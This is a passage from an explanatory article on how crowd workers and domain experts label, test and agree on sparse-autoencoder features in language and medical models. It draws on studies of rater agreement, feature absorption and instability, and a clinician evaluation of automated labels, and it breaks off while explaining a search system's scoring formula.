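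Earlier studies typically showed raters only the images that activated a neuron most strongly, which can lead raters to agree on a wrong label. For example, one neuron in the study seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and other mountain goats. If every image shows an ibex, the raters will all approve the label "animals", because they see no images of the dogs and birds that the neuron ignores. Kappa can't be used to detect this error, because when every rater says yes to every image, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

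Oikarinen and colleagues instead score a label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a collection of images. The label "animals" scores badly because the neuron stays off for thousands of animal images. But this method requires people to judge whether the concept is present in each image. The collection had 50,000 images and each rating cost 0.4 cents, so with three raters per image, checking one label for one neuron would cost about $600. Checking a few thousand neurons could cost around a million dollars.

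The ratings were also unreliable. Workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, perhaps partly because they spent only about 15 seconds on each task of 15 images. Errors matter most when a concept is rare. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images show an ibex, and a worker has the same 23% error rate whether or not an ibex is present. The worker would find about 38 of the 50, but would also report an ibex in almost 11,500 images without one.

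To reduce the cost, the researchers first changed which images the workers saw. They used SigLIP, a cheap automated model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to predict where each concept would appear. The software then drew more often from the images likely to affect the correlation most, such as those where the neuron was strongly active and SigLIP predicted the concept. It made a fifth of its draws at random from the whole collection in case SigLIP was wrong. The calculation gave an image less weight the more likely it was to be drawn, so that the uneven sampling would not distort the result. This sampling method cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

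They then changed how to combine several workers' answers. Majority vote ignores how rare the concept is, so they used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is really present:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{present})\,P(\text{present})}{P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{present})\,P(\text{present}) + P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{absent})\,P(\text{absent})}$$

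If three workers each err 23% of the time and a concept has a 5% chance of being in an image before they vote, the formula gives a probability of only 15% when two say yes and one says no. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but because the concept is rare, it is more likely that it is absent and two workers are wrong than that it is present and one is wrong. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%. SigLIP can also supply the starting probability separately for each image. If that probability is 50%, two yes votes out of three raise it to 77%.

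This method cut the number of ratings needed per image about threefold, and the two changes together cut the total cost by a factor of about 40. The main study tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images and three workers for each pair. It cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for the older approach. Even the best labelling method, the only one designed to describe a neuron's whole range of activations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the images that activated a neuron most strongly and produced overly specific labels.

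The study also measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which can be used with more than two raters. Before the main study, the researchers ran a trial with ten neurons, using image categories they considered fairly unambiguous as labels. Three of the researchers also rated samples from the trial.

| Raters | Labels | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | Clear image categories | 0.77 |
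| Crowd workers | Clear image categories | 0.40 |
| Crowd workers | Automated labels, ResNet-50 model | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers | Automated labels, ViT-B-16 model | 0.19 |

The top two rows cover the same ten neurons and the same kind of label, so the gap between them probably reflects how carefully people worked. The lower rows suggest that unclear labels reduce agreement further. One automated label, for example, was "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply to an image. The comparison is rough, since kappa also depends on how common the concept is among the images shown.

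Clinicians who take their time might get closer to the researchers' 0.77 than to the workers' 0.40 when a label is clear. Their knowledge would help because a lay rater may favour a simple label over a more accurate one that uses specialist terms. But expertise can't help if nobody can apply the label. The formula for combining answers needs care with experts because it assumes that each image has a true answer and that raters make mistakes independently, and clinicians who trained together may share a mistake.

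There are fewer figures for features of language models. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, two people worked on the same 40 features. Their success rates correlated at 0.87, so they mostly found the same features easy or hard. Both were interpretability researchers, and each saw only three to five sets of passages per feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so a language model's measured agreement with "human judgement" can depend quite heavily on which person it is compared with.

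The choice of passages also matters. People found the odd one out 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, compared with 64% when they came from the whole range. This agreement doesn't extend to names. Two physicians could both spot the one passage out of five that is unrelated to chest pain, then label the other four differently.

### Physicians who choose different names

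Margetis and colleagues, physicians and researchers at Mount Sinai Health System and Brown University, consider disagreement over labels a basic obstacle to using autoencoders in medicine. In their chest-pain example, one physician labels a feature "myocardial infarction" and another labels it "unstable angina." They reason that if labels depend on who writes them, two hospitals could interpret the same kind of feature differently. They call this the "ground truth paradox" because experts are supposed to provide the correct answers against which everything else is checked, but they disagree.

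Their article is a viewpoint rather than an experiment, and its chest-pain feature is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often physicians would disagree or whether the proposed remedies would work.

Margetis and colleagues recommend keeping every physician's answer. If six out of ten write "myocardial infarction" and four write "unstable angina", the record should show both counts so that later readers can see that the vote was close. They also want studies to report agreement between raters and to hold calibration rounds in which physicians practise with a common set of instructions. Each physician should record the reason for a label, and a senior physician would decide only the cases that remain unclear after these steps. The team also recommends involving several hospitals, to share the cost and to avoid relying on one institution's habits.

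Recorded reasons may be the most useful of these for features, because they give a colleague much more to check than a label alone. If a physician writes "myocardial infarction, because troponin is among the strongest words", a colleague can test that claim.

Calibration should reduce careless differences, but it can also raise kappa by teaching everyone the same wrong habit. If the instructions tell physicians to label a feature by its most specific diagnosis, they will agree on "myocardial infarction" even if the feature also responds to unstable angina. Reporting kappa before and after calibration would at least show how much of the agreement came from the instructions.

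Margetis and colleagues propose replacing majority vote with a consensus that gives more weight to physicians whose labels are consistent and whose reasons others can learn to apply. This has a similar risk, since a physician can be consistently wrong. Leaving the decision to a senior physician also has limits, because seniority brings knowledge of heart disease and the dispute is about what activates a component of a language model. A few test sentences could settle it more reliably.

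The word "paradox" probably overstates the difficulty, because physicians who disagree about a feature can test their descriptions. Anyone with access to the model can enter new text and read off the feature's activation, whereas a patient's true diagnosis may never become known. But testing can't settle which of two equally accurate descriptions is more useful, or what a disputed medical term should mean.

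### Mistakes, disputed terms and levels of detail

Some disagreement comes from misreading the evidence, as when a physician labels the chest-pain feature "pulmonary embolism" because one passage mentions breathlessness. Rereading the passages, asking a second reader or trying a few test sentences should correct the label.

Other labels differ only in their level of detail. Myocardial infarction and unstable angina are both forms of acute coronary syndrome, so a third physician could choose the broader term without contradicting either colleague about the passages. If the feature responds equally to both conditions, "acute coronary syndrome" is the right label, because each narrower label covers only half of what the feature responds to.

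Pew's survey team wanted separate topics for financial security and financial difficulty, but people used such similar words for both that the model couldn't separate them. In a sample of answers that the team read, 77% mentioned money in a positive way and 23% in a neutral or negative one. Someone who looked mainly at the positive answers could easily have labelled the combined topic "financial security". The team chose money in general, the most specific label that fit the whole topic.

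A third group of disagreements arises because experts use a term differently, and these would remain even if everyone had complete information. Cardiologists have competing definitions of how large a rise in troponin after a heart procedure counts as a heart attack. Two of them could examine the same feature, agree about every case that activates it, and still differ over whether "myocardial infarction" is the right label. Pathologists have a similar problem with Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. More tests on the model won't settle such a dispute. Stating the definition in the label, such as the troponin threshold, helps more.

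Kappa alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose one clinician says yes to 20 passages out of 100, and another says yes to only eight, all of them among the 20. Kappa is about 0.52, not far from the 0.44 of the first pair of clinicians. But the first pair disagreed in both directions, while here one clinician reads the label more broadly. An analyst can see the difference in the table of answers and ask the two clinicians where they draw the line. Having the same person judge some passages again a few weeks later also helps, because careless mistakes will tend to fall on different passages the second time, while a difference in definition should reappear on the same ones.

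Labellers may also differ because they saw different evidence. One of Pew's topics consisted of little more than the words "health" and "healthy", and anyone who looked only at the words would reasonably have called it "health". The team read the answers and found that people who used these words nearly always meant being in good health, while those with health problems tended to write about "surgery" or "medication". The team therefore labelled the topic "being in good health", but warned that the label might not hold for other texts. *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis* criticises researchers for naming topics by "eyeballing", a quick and unsystematic look at the top words. An expert who labels a feature from the first few passages on its page does much the same thing.

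### How specialists settled on names for topics

Topic models have been in use for about twenty years, so specialists have more experience with them than with autoencoder features. Schofield, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *My Very Subjective Human Interpretation*, interviewed 15 people who had used topic models to explore large collections of text, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. Seven had taught themselves to program, four had some training in computing and four had degrees in computational subjects, so they knew more about software than many domain experts do. The interviews, held in 2020, are evidence of how specialists work, but they did not measure how often the specialists agreed.

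The participants' knowledge of their texts helped them most in deciding whether a surprising topic was a discovery or a fault. For example, a specialist might notice that an apparently coherent topic reflects one author's habits, or that two similar terms come from unrelated fields. One participant, who studied parliamentary documents, found that place names often dominated the topics. Another found that some topics got low automatic quality scores although they made sense to someone who knew how people in that field talk. If this specialist and an outsider had both judged those topics, their kappa would have been low, and the outsider would have been wrong.

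Several participants checked their names for topics by asking colleagues, either from their own discipline or from another one relevant to the texts, whether they agreed. A colleague from the same discipline can catch a misread term but may share the labeller's assumptions, which someone from another discipline is more likely to question. A physician naming a feature about drug dosing, for example, could ask both another physician and a pharmacist.

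Participants also worried about finding what they expected. One said it would be easy to adjust a topic model until it showed that *Moby Dick* is about whales, and described colleagues who feared that too much adjustment would be unethical. But another, who studied a community on Twitter, came to trust the model over their own "very subjective, not extremely online, human interpretation" after it found differences in vocabulary they had missed. Schofield and colleagues recommend that software help people document such decisions so that others can check them.

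All 15 participants had to decide how many topics the model should produce. Too few topics merge separate themes, and too many make each topic very narrow. Some participants tried several numbers and compared the results. One, who worked on a collection of blog posts, knew that one theme belonged to a particular author and used it as a test: if the theme was merged into a larger topic, the number of topics was too low.

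The size of an autoencoder is a similar choice, because a larger one tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. Machine-learning researchers usually choose the size before any domain expert sees a feature page. Physicians who disagree over whether to name a feature "myocardial infarction" or "unstable angina" may be looking at one that covers both, and a larger autoencoder might give each condition its own feature.

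## How a label is tested, and which mistakes the tests catch

A specialist can test a label without writing code, using the test box and steering control on a feature page. The main skill is choosing sentences that could prove the label wrong. It helps to write down a prediction before entering each sentence, because almost any result can seem to fit a label afterwards.

### A testing sequence

1. Write several sentences that should switch the feature on and several that should not, and enter them all.
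2. Take a sentence that switches the feature on and change one element at a time.
3. Read passages that activate the feature weakly and check whether the label still fits.
4. Turn the feature up or remove it, then do the same to several random features for comparison.

Here is an invented example. A feature has the label "anticoagulant treatment", and a pharmacist enters "For his heart, the farmer has a prescription for warfarin." The feature comes on at "warfarin", as the label predicts. The pharmacist then tries three variations:

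- "For his heart, the farmer has a prescription for a blood thinner" keeps the treatment but drops the drug's name.
- "For his heart, the farmer has no prescription for warfarin" keeps the name but drops the treatment.
- "For his rats, the farmer has a box of warfarin" keeps the name but has nothing to do with medicine, because warfarin is also a rat poison.

If the label is right, the feature should activate for the blood thinner and not for the other two. Any other result would mean revising the label, and the revision would depend on the result.

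| Warfarin | Blood thinner | No prescription | Rat poison | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | off | It stands |
| on | off | off | off | Narrow it, perhaps to "treatment with warfarin" |
| on | on | on | off | Widen it to "anticoagulant drugs", whether or not anyone takes them |
| on | on | on | on | Widen it to "anticoagulants in any use" |
| on | off | on | on | Reject it, since the feature probably responds to the word "warfarin" |

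The pharmacist should try other drugs, such as heparin and apixaban, before settling on any of these labels. In the second row, for example, the feature might respond to text about treatment with any anticoagulant, as long as the text names the drug.

The rat poison sentence also breaks the rule about changing only one element, because it replaces both "heart" and "prescription". If the feature stays off, the pharmacist can enter "For his heart, the farmer has a box of warfarin" to find out which change mattered. Word order matters too. In "The farmer has warfarin for his rats", the activation at "warfarin" can't reflect the word "rats", because it comes later.

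Real results can also fall between "on" and "off". If the activation falls from 18 to 6 when the farmer has no prescription, the feature is sensitive to treatment but doesn't depend on it entirely. The pharmacist could add this to the label, although automated scoring may give such a careful label a lower score.

A pharmacist can also test distinctions that a lay reader would miss. Many people call aspirin a blood thinner, but it acts on platelets and pharmacists don't class it as an anticoagulant. If the feature responds to aspirin as strongly as to warfarin, "blood thinners" is a better label than "anticoagulants".

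For the third step, suppose many weakly activating passages are about nosebleeds and surgery. The pharmacist could widen the label to include bleeding, or state that "anticoagulants" describes only the strong activations.

The last step tests the feature's effect. The pharmacist turns the feature up while the model continues "At the appointment, the doctor explained that". If the continuation is about bleeding risks and blood tests, the feature seems to promote text about anticoagulants. But turning up any feature far enough can distort the text, and this prompt could lead to medical topics anyway. So the pharmacist also turns up several random features, then asks a colleague to pick out the anticoagulant text without knowing which feature produced it. If the colleague can't, the label should describe only what switches the feature on.

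Random features make a fairer comparison when they resemble the feature under test. In their removal experiment, Liu and Deng matched the random features to the tested ones in both strength and position. Removing a random feature typically changed the top word's score by 0.02 to 0.13, compared with 0.8 to 7.1 for a feature with a coherent list of promoted words.

Another control is to test the model on a task that the feature shouldn't affect. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes three medical features in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy on medical exam questions in English, Spanish and French, but not on questions about philosophy, world religions and global facts. The features were also active on ordinary medical prose, so they weren't responding only to multiple-choice questions.

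### Four labelling mistakes

One mistake is to fit the label to the strongest examples. A feature page shows only text that activates the feature, so a labeller can describe every passage correctly and still not know how much similar text the feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, including the ten strongest, and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

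The new passages seem to have been fair tests. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The 82 features are only 6% of the group, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled because they were rare or didn't reliably respond to shortened passages. The remaining features may therefore be simpler than average.

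Entering new sentences, as in the first step, catches this mistake. Tian and colleagues did not study domain experts, but *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) may show a related problem in that group. Five medical experts used automated labels to predict whether a feature would activate on each of 30 passages. Their combined predictions were wrong for three passages. In all three, the feature activated when the experts expected it not to, so those labels may have been too narrow.

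A second mistake is to label a feature with a concept when it is responding to particular words. Earlier researchers had treated features as signs of reasoning if they were much more active in text with step-by-step reasoning than in other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the 100 features with the largest difference in each model and layer. They added a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature to text without any reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, though some only slightly. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

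They then examined 248 features that had passed this test. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what pattern each feature responded to and to write two kinds of counterexample: text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and real reasoning reworded to avoid the pattern. The model had up to ten rounds to produce text of the first kind that activated the feature and text of the second kind that didn't. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

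This standard is strict, because a determined search might find a few exceptions to almost any label. The result also doesn't rule out internal activity related to reasoning in the models, since that activity could be spread over many features. But specialists can usefully copy the method by inserting a suspicious word into unrelated text and then expressing the concept without that word.

Ma and colleagues selected their features automatically, so this is not evidence about domain experts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) may offer a medical example. It lists a "Lapse" feature as clinically relevant, with examples of prolapse of the mitral valve and of the uterus. A clinician might label this feature "organ prolapse", but it could also be responding to the letters "lapse". Checking whether it activates on "The leukaemia relapsed" would help to decide.

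A third mistake is to treat a description of a feature's input as a description of its effect. The evidence for this comes from automated labels, such as those Parkhamchuk and Payne checked, but experts who see only passages know no more about a feature's effect than automated labelers do.

Steering or removing a feature exposes this mistake, and labellers can avoid it by describing the feature's inputs and outputs separately. In *From Input to Output* (2026), people rated how well one description fitted a feature's inputs and another fitted its outputs, then marked the relation between the two as "equivalent", "shift" or "break". Two annotators independently assessed 40 features and agreed on 92.5% of their decisions about whether the overall interpretation was plausible, with a kappa of 0.83. A pharmacist using the same form might mark "shift" for a feature that activates on drug names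 and promotes words about bleeding.

A fourth mistake is to impose a specialist's category on a broader pattern. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a pattern in a model's activity that distinguished coherent sentences from incoherent ones and predicted how the model would classify them. The paper avoids calling this pattern "impossibility" because the model often confused different kinds of incoherence and called them all paradoxes. The pattern seemed closer to a general signal that a sentence is hard to interpret in the ordinary way.

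Changing one element at a time catches this mistake if the specialist also tests neighbouring categories, as the pharmacist did with aspirin. Different legal factors can also share a feature. Some of the clearest evidence involving domain experts' own categories comes from pathologists and an image model.

### A full test with pathologists' concepts

Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 describe increasingly abnormal prostate tissue. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (November 2026) tested whether a grading system relied on features named after the structures pathologists look for. The system analyses images, but the test could be adapted for text.

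An existing pathology model turned each small square of tissue into a list of numbers, and an autoencoder rewrote the list as a combination of 2,048 features. The feature names came from an existing collection of tissue samples, called cores, in which three pathologists had separately outlined structures such as sieve-like "cribriform" glands or cords of tumour cells. The researchers used 812 of these cores to train the autoencoder further, so that small groups of features would predict what fraction of the three pathologists had marked each structure. This training gave names to 69 features in six groups and left the other 1,979 unnamed.

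A separate network used all 2,048 features to assign Gleason patterns. To test whether it relied on the named ones, the researchers set the features named for one pattern to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. On 100 of the slides, they also set 20 random sets of unnamed features to zero, each the same size as the named set and active about as often.

| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in matching predictions, all 506 test slides | Change on 100 slides | Change after random removals, same 100 slides |
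|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For every pattern, removing the named features reduced the predictions far more than any of the 20 random removals did, so the network depends on these features. Removing the features for well-formed glands, which belong to pattern 3, also raised pattern 4 predictions by 52%. This suggests that the network rates tissue as more abnormal without evidence of well-formed glands.

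About half of the pattern 4 predictions remained, so unnamed features must also carry evidence for that pattern. One likely reason is that the pathologists marked too few examples of glomeruloid glands, a pattern 4 structure, to form a separate group. A set of names can therefore be useful even if it omits much of what a system relies on.

The random sets are a good control, but a stricter one is possible. The named features carry a median of 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue, compared with 12% in other tissue. The random sets matched the named features in how often they were active, but apparently not in which tissue. Removing unnamed features that are active mainly in tumours would show more clearly whether the named structures matter or whether removing any tumour-related features would do similar damage.

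A large effect also doesn't prove that a name is right. Removing the five features named after comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside a tumour, eliminated 65% of pattern 5 predictions. But when the researchers compared each feature with the pathologists' outlines on other cores, only one of the five matched comedonecrosis better than any other structure. Of the 12 features named after solid groups of tumour cells, only three matched that structure best. Most features in both groups also belonged to the group for cords, probably because the structures tend to occur together. Here the pathologists' categories are finer than the pattern the features follow. In contrast, all 16 features named after well-formed glands matched those glands best.

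This study also differs from ordinary labelling because the researchers changed the features to fit the pathologists' outlines. The results show that the grading network uses features shaped by those concepts, but not that the original pathology model had learned them on its own.

### When the fault is in the feature

Sometimes a label fails because the autoencoder has divided the model's activity awkwardly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two forms of this problem, feature splitting and feature absorption. Larger autoencoders split broad features into narrower ones, which can help, for example when a feature for "bank" becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks. But a labeller who finds a "river bank" feature can't conclude that the model has no broader one.

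Absorption causes more trouble. A feature that responds to words starting with S may stay off at "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its job. The sparsity loss explains why. Suppose the model's activity at "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, *s* for "starts with S" and *t* for the word "short". An autoencoder can copy this sum with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with a single feature that points between the two directions:

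$$x = s + t = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Both copies are perfect, but the two features have a total activation of 2, while the single feature has an activation of only √2, or about 1.4. The single feature therefore has a lower sparsity loss, so training tends to produce it. The "starts with S" feature then still activates on most other S-words but has an unexplained gap at "short".

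An anticoagulant feature could have the same kind of gap, coming on for heparin and apixaban but not for warfarin, because warfarin has its own feature. A pharmacist who tested only warfarin would wrongly reject the label. Testing several drugs would reveal that warfarin is an exception that makes no pharmacological sense, which is a reason to check what other features are on at "warfarin". Changing the label to "anticoagulants except warfarin" would make it accurate but wouldn't fix the gap, which is a quirk of the autoencoder.

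To test for absorption, researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a chosen concept from the model's activity. Absorption is likely if the probe finds the concept at "warfarin" while the anticoagulant feature is off and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used first letters as test concepts because the right answers are known. To detect splitting, it compared probes that could use one, two or more features. A second feature raised accuracy sharply for the letter L, which suggests that the autoencoder had split that concept in two, but made little difference for N.

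They found more absorption in autoencoders that were larger or had fewer features active at once. Tian and colleagues found that features in larger autoencoders failed to activate on more of the text that resembled their examples. A larger autoencoder may therefore give a specialist more precise features but make each one less reliable as a detector.

Researchers can find another problem only by training the autoencoder again. Training begins from random numbers set by a value called the seed, and a different seed can produce different features even with the same model and text. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. They counted two features as the same if the angle between their directions was less than about 46 degrees. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of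 the other autoencoders, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

The unstable features tended to be less important. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. A domain expert who works on features about concepts is therefore probably working with the more stable ones, although a sensible label doesn't guarantee that a feature is stable.

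Stability also depends on how many features the autoencoder keeps active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 64 active, about 64% of features in a small model had matches in both of two other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active and to 3% with 256. Most features in the 256-feature setting were almost never active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which autoencoders for the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

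The tests on a feature page can't detect this problem. An unstable feature may respond to sentences exactly as its label predicts and still be missing from the next autoencoder. Training several autoencoders to check takes a lot of computation, but Lim and colleagues found that measurements from a single one can help predict which features are stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier that used six such measurements ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most informative measurement was how close a feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be easier to find again.

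Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of the model's activity in every autoencoder, but that each autoencoder divides the region differently. Unstable features are therefore not just noise, and it may be safer to name a group of features than a single one. The Gleason study supports this. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming process seven times, including three times with newly trained autoencoders, and the accuracy of five of the six groups changed by less than 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The accuracy of the smallest group, comedonecrosis, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

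### When a feature represents something

Even if a label passes every test, that doesn't settle what it means to say that the feature represents anticoagulant treatment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, which is the thing inside the system, from its content, which is what it stands for. Here the vehicle is a direction in the model's activity. Researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that finding a vehicle also settles its content.

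Correlation alone can't settle what an internal state represents. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that if reliable correlation were enough, a state would represent many things at once, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. We would also have no basis for saying that a state misrepresented something. Williams and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a representation is about cats or about cat-shaped things. The pharmacist has the same difficulty when the feature activates on rat poison. It might represent treatment and have activated in error, or it might represent warfarin in general and have activated correctly.

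*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The model's activity must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Test sentences provide evidence on the first criterion, and removing the feature provides evidence on the second.

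Misrepresentation is harder to test. If the pharmacist widens the label after every unexpected activation, eventually no activation will count as an error. The pharmacist can avoid this by also checking how the feature affects what the model writes. Suppose the feature activates for rat poison and the model then writes that the farmer needs regular blood tests, but stops doing so when the pharmacist removes the feature. This would be some reason to say that the feature represents treatment and was wrong on this occasion. If the model instead writes sensibly about pest control, "warfarin" is probably the better label.

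Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion, the possibility of error, is necessary. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for whether something is a representation need not include this criterion.

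Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has a single correct set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one level as real, so splitting may let researchers choose a level of detail. A hospital that wants to find every mention of an anticoagulant would prefer one broad feature, while a pharmacologist studying how drugs interact might want separate features for warfarin and heparin. The argument helps less with absorption, because a feature for every anticoagulant except warfarin would suit neither the hospital nor the pharmacologist.

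Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that features are not the basic parts from which a model builds word meanings. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and someone could reassemble the words from them, but no one could learn from the strips what the words mean. Similarly, an autoencoder's ability to rebuild a model's activity from features doesn't make those features units of meaning. Their readable labels are some evidence that they are, but Grindrod finds that many features are too specific for this role or concern grammar or computer code instead.

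Grindrod's examples also show what a specialist in language can notice. One feature that activates on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* has an automated label about physical actions involving force or effort. Grindrod looked at the passages that activate it most strongly, which include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and concluded that it seems to respond to verbs whose subject or object is a part of the body. This is still a hypothesis, since he based it on the strongest passages. Comparing "his knees buckled" with "the shelf buckled" would be a good first test.

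## Clinicians and the features of medical models

Grindrod's label for the verbs about body parts still needs a test on new sentences. Clinicians have run this kind of test on medical features. In *Explanations that Transfer*, five clinicians working with Doctolib, a French healthcare company, predicted activations from automated labels.

### Thirty labels and thirty passages

The study examines a medical search system built on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The system ranks passages by how closely their lists match the list for the user's question. To find out what the lists contain, the researchers trained an autoencoder to rewrite them in terms of features. The version they examined most closely has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 can be active for any text. The training data came from CURE, a collection of 244,600 passages and 2,000 questions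 from ten medical fields. Training also included a loss term that falls when a question and a relevant passage activate similar features, so judgements of relevance partly shaped the features.

MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, wrote the labels. For each feature, it read the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most strongly, along with two passages that didn't activate it. It then produced a topic of one to three words, a short description and some keywords. For example, one feature has the topic "bone" and a description that mentions bone tissue, regeneration and remodelling.

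Each of the five clinicians read a feature's label and a passage, then independently rated from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes") whether the passage would activate the feature. The test had 30 features and 30 passages, apparently one per feature, and half of the passages activated their feature. The researchers averaged the clinicians' ratings.

The averages correlated at 0.81 with the right answers. A randomly chosen activating passage has a higher average than a randomly chosen non-activating one about 92% of the time. As yes-or-no predictions, the averages were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms.

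### How much 27 out of 30 can show

This is good evidence that clinicians can understand and apply some automated labels. But with only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. The clinicians correctly rejected all 15 non-activating passages and recognised 12 of the 15 activating ones. The interval for the activating passages alone is wider, from about 55% to 93%.

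One passage is also weak evidence about any single label. If MedGemma had labelled the bone feature "dentistry", and the feature's only passage was a non-activating one about asthma, the clinicians would have answered no and the wrong label would have counted as a success.

The features were probably among the easiest. The researchers drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, the top 2.5% of about 2,400 scored features. A language model could already use the labels of these features to predict activations. Nobody knows how well the clinicians would do with a typical label.

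The passages may also have been easier than average. In the automated version of the task, a passage counted as activating only if the feature was among the 20 strongest for that passage, and the clinicians' test seems to have used the same rule. Labels predict weaker activations less well. MedGemma's estimate of the chance that a feature was active averaged 0.46 when the feature was among the five strongest for a passage. The average was 0.13 for the weakest active features, not far above the 0.06 for features that were off.

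Averaging the ratings would also have improved the result. If five clinicians are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The combined score of 27 out of 30 could therefore have come from clinicians who were each wrong about one passage in four. Their mistakes were probably not fully independent, because they all read the same labels, so averaging may have helped less. The study reports no individual scores and no measure of agreement. Margetis and colleagues argue that physicians will label the same feature differently, but the study can't test this because the clinicians didn't write any labels.

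The type of model also limits the result. The features come from the final output of an embedding model, which represents text but doesn't generate it, so they don't make any next word more likely. Each feature describes a whole passage instead of a particular word. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about whether clinicians can understand how a feature affects what a model writes.

### Why the automated judge's 0.44 is not comparable

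MedGemma also predicted activations from the labels, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the right answers. The clinicians' figure was almost twice as high, but the two were calculated very differently.

| | Clinicians | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 30 of the 60 best-scored | about 2,400 |
| Passages | 30 in total | up to six per feature |
| Answers | average of five people | one model's estimate |
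| Correlation | across all 30 passages | for each feature, then averaged |
| Result | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The choice of features probably matters most. The 60 best-scored features are the ones whose activations a language model predicted well, so MedGemma's average for them is almost certainly much higher than 0.44. That average would be slightly too high, because a feature with only six test passages can reach the top 60 partly by luck. A fair comparison would give MedGemma the same 30 labels and new passages, but the study doesn't report one.

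The automated results are more useful for comparing types of label because they use the same features and passages for each type. The correlation was 0.440 with MedGemma's written descriptions. A list of words that were unusually common in the activating texts, which a simple formula can produce, did just as well at 0.439. Giving MedGemma the activating texts instead of a label lowered the correlation to 0.308. Clinicians might do better with the texts, since they could notice a pattern that the label leaves out, but the study didn't test this.

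The researchers then used the same labels on five other medical collections, and the correlation for written descriptions fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. The labels still helped, but a clinician who has checked a label on journal articles should check it again before relying on it elsewhere.

### A search that found the wrong patients

The study also uses features to explain individual search results. One question is which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), and how often. A passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. It is about harlequin ichthyosis, a severe skin disease present from birth, and recommends testing blood lipids and liver function at the start of treatment, after a month and then every three months. A passage about monitoring acne patients ranked fourth, although it doesn't mention newborns and CURE classifies it as not relevant.

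The system's score for a passage is the sum, over all features, of the feature's activation on the question times its activation on the passage. With *q* for the question and *p* for the passage, and both lists scaled to length 1:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

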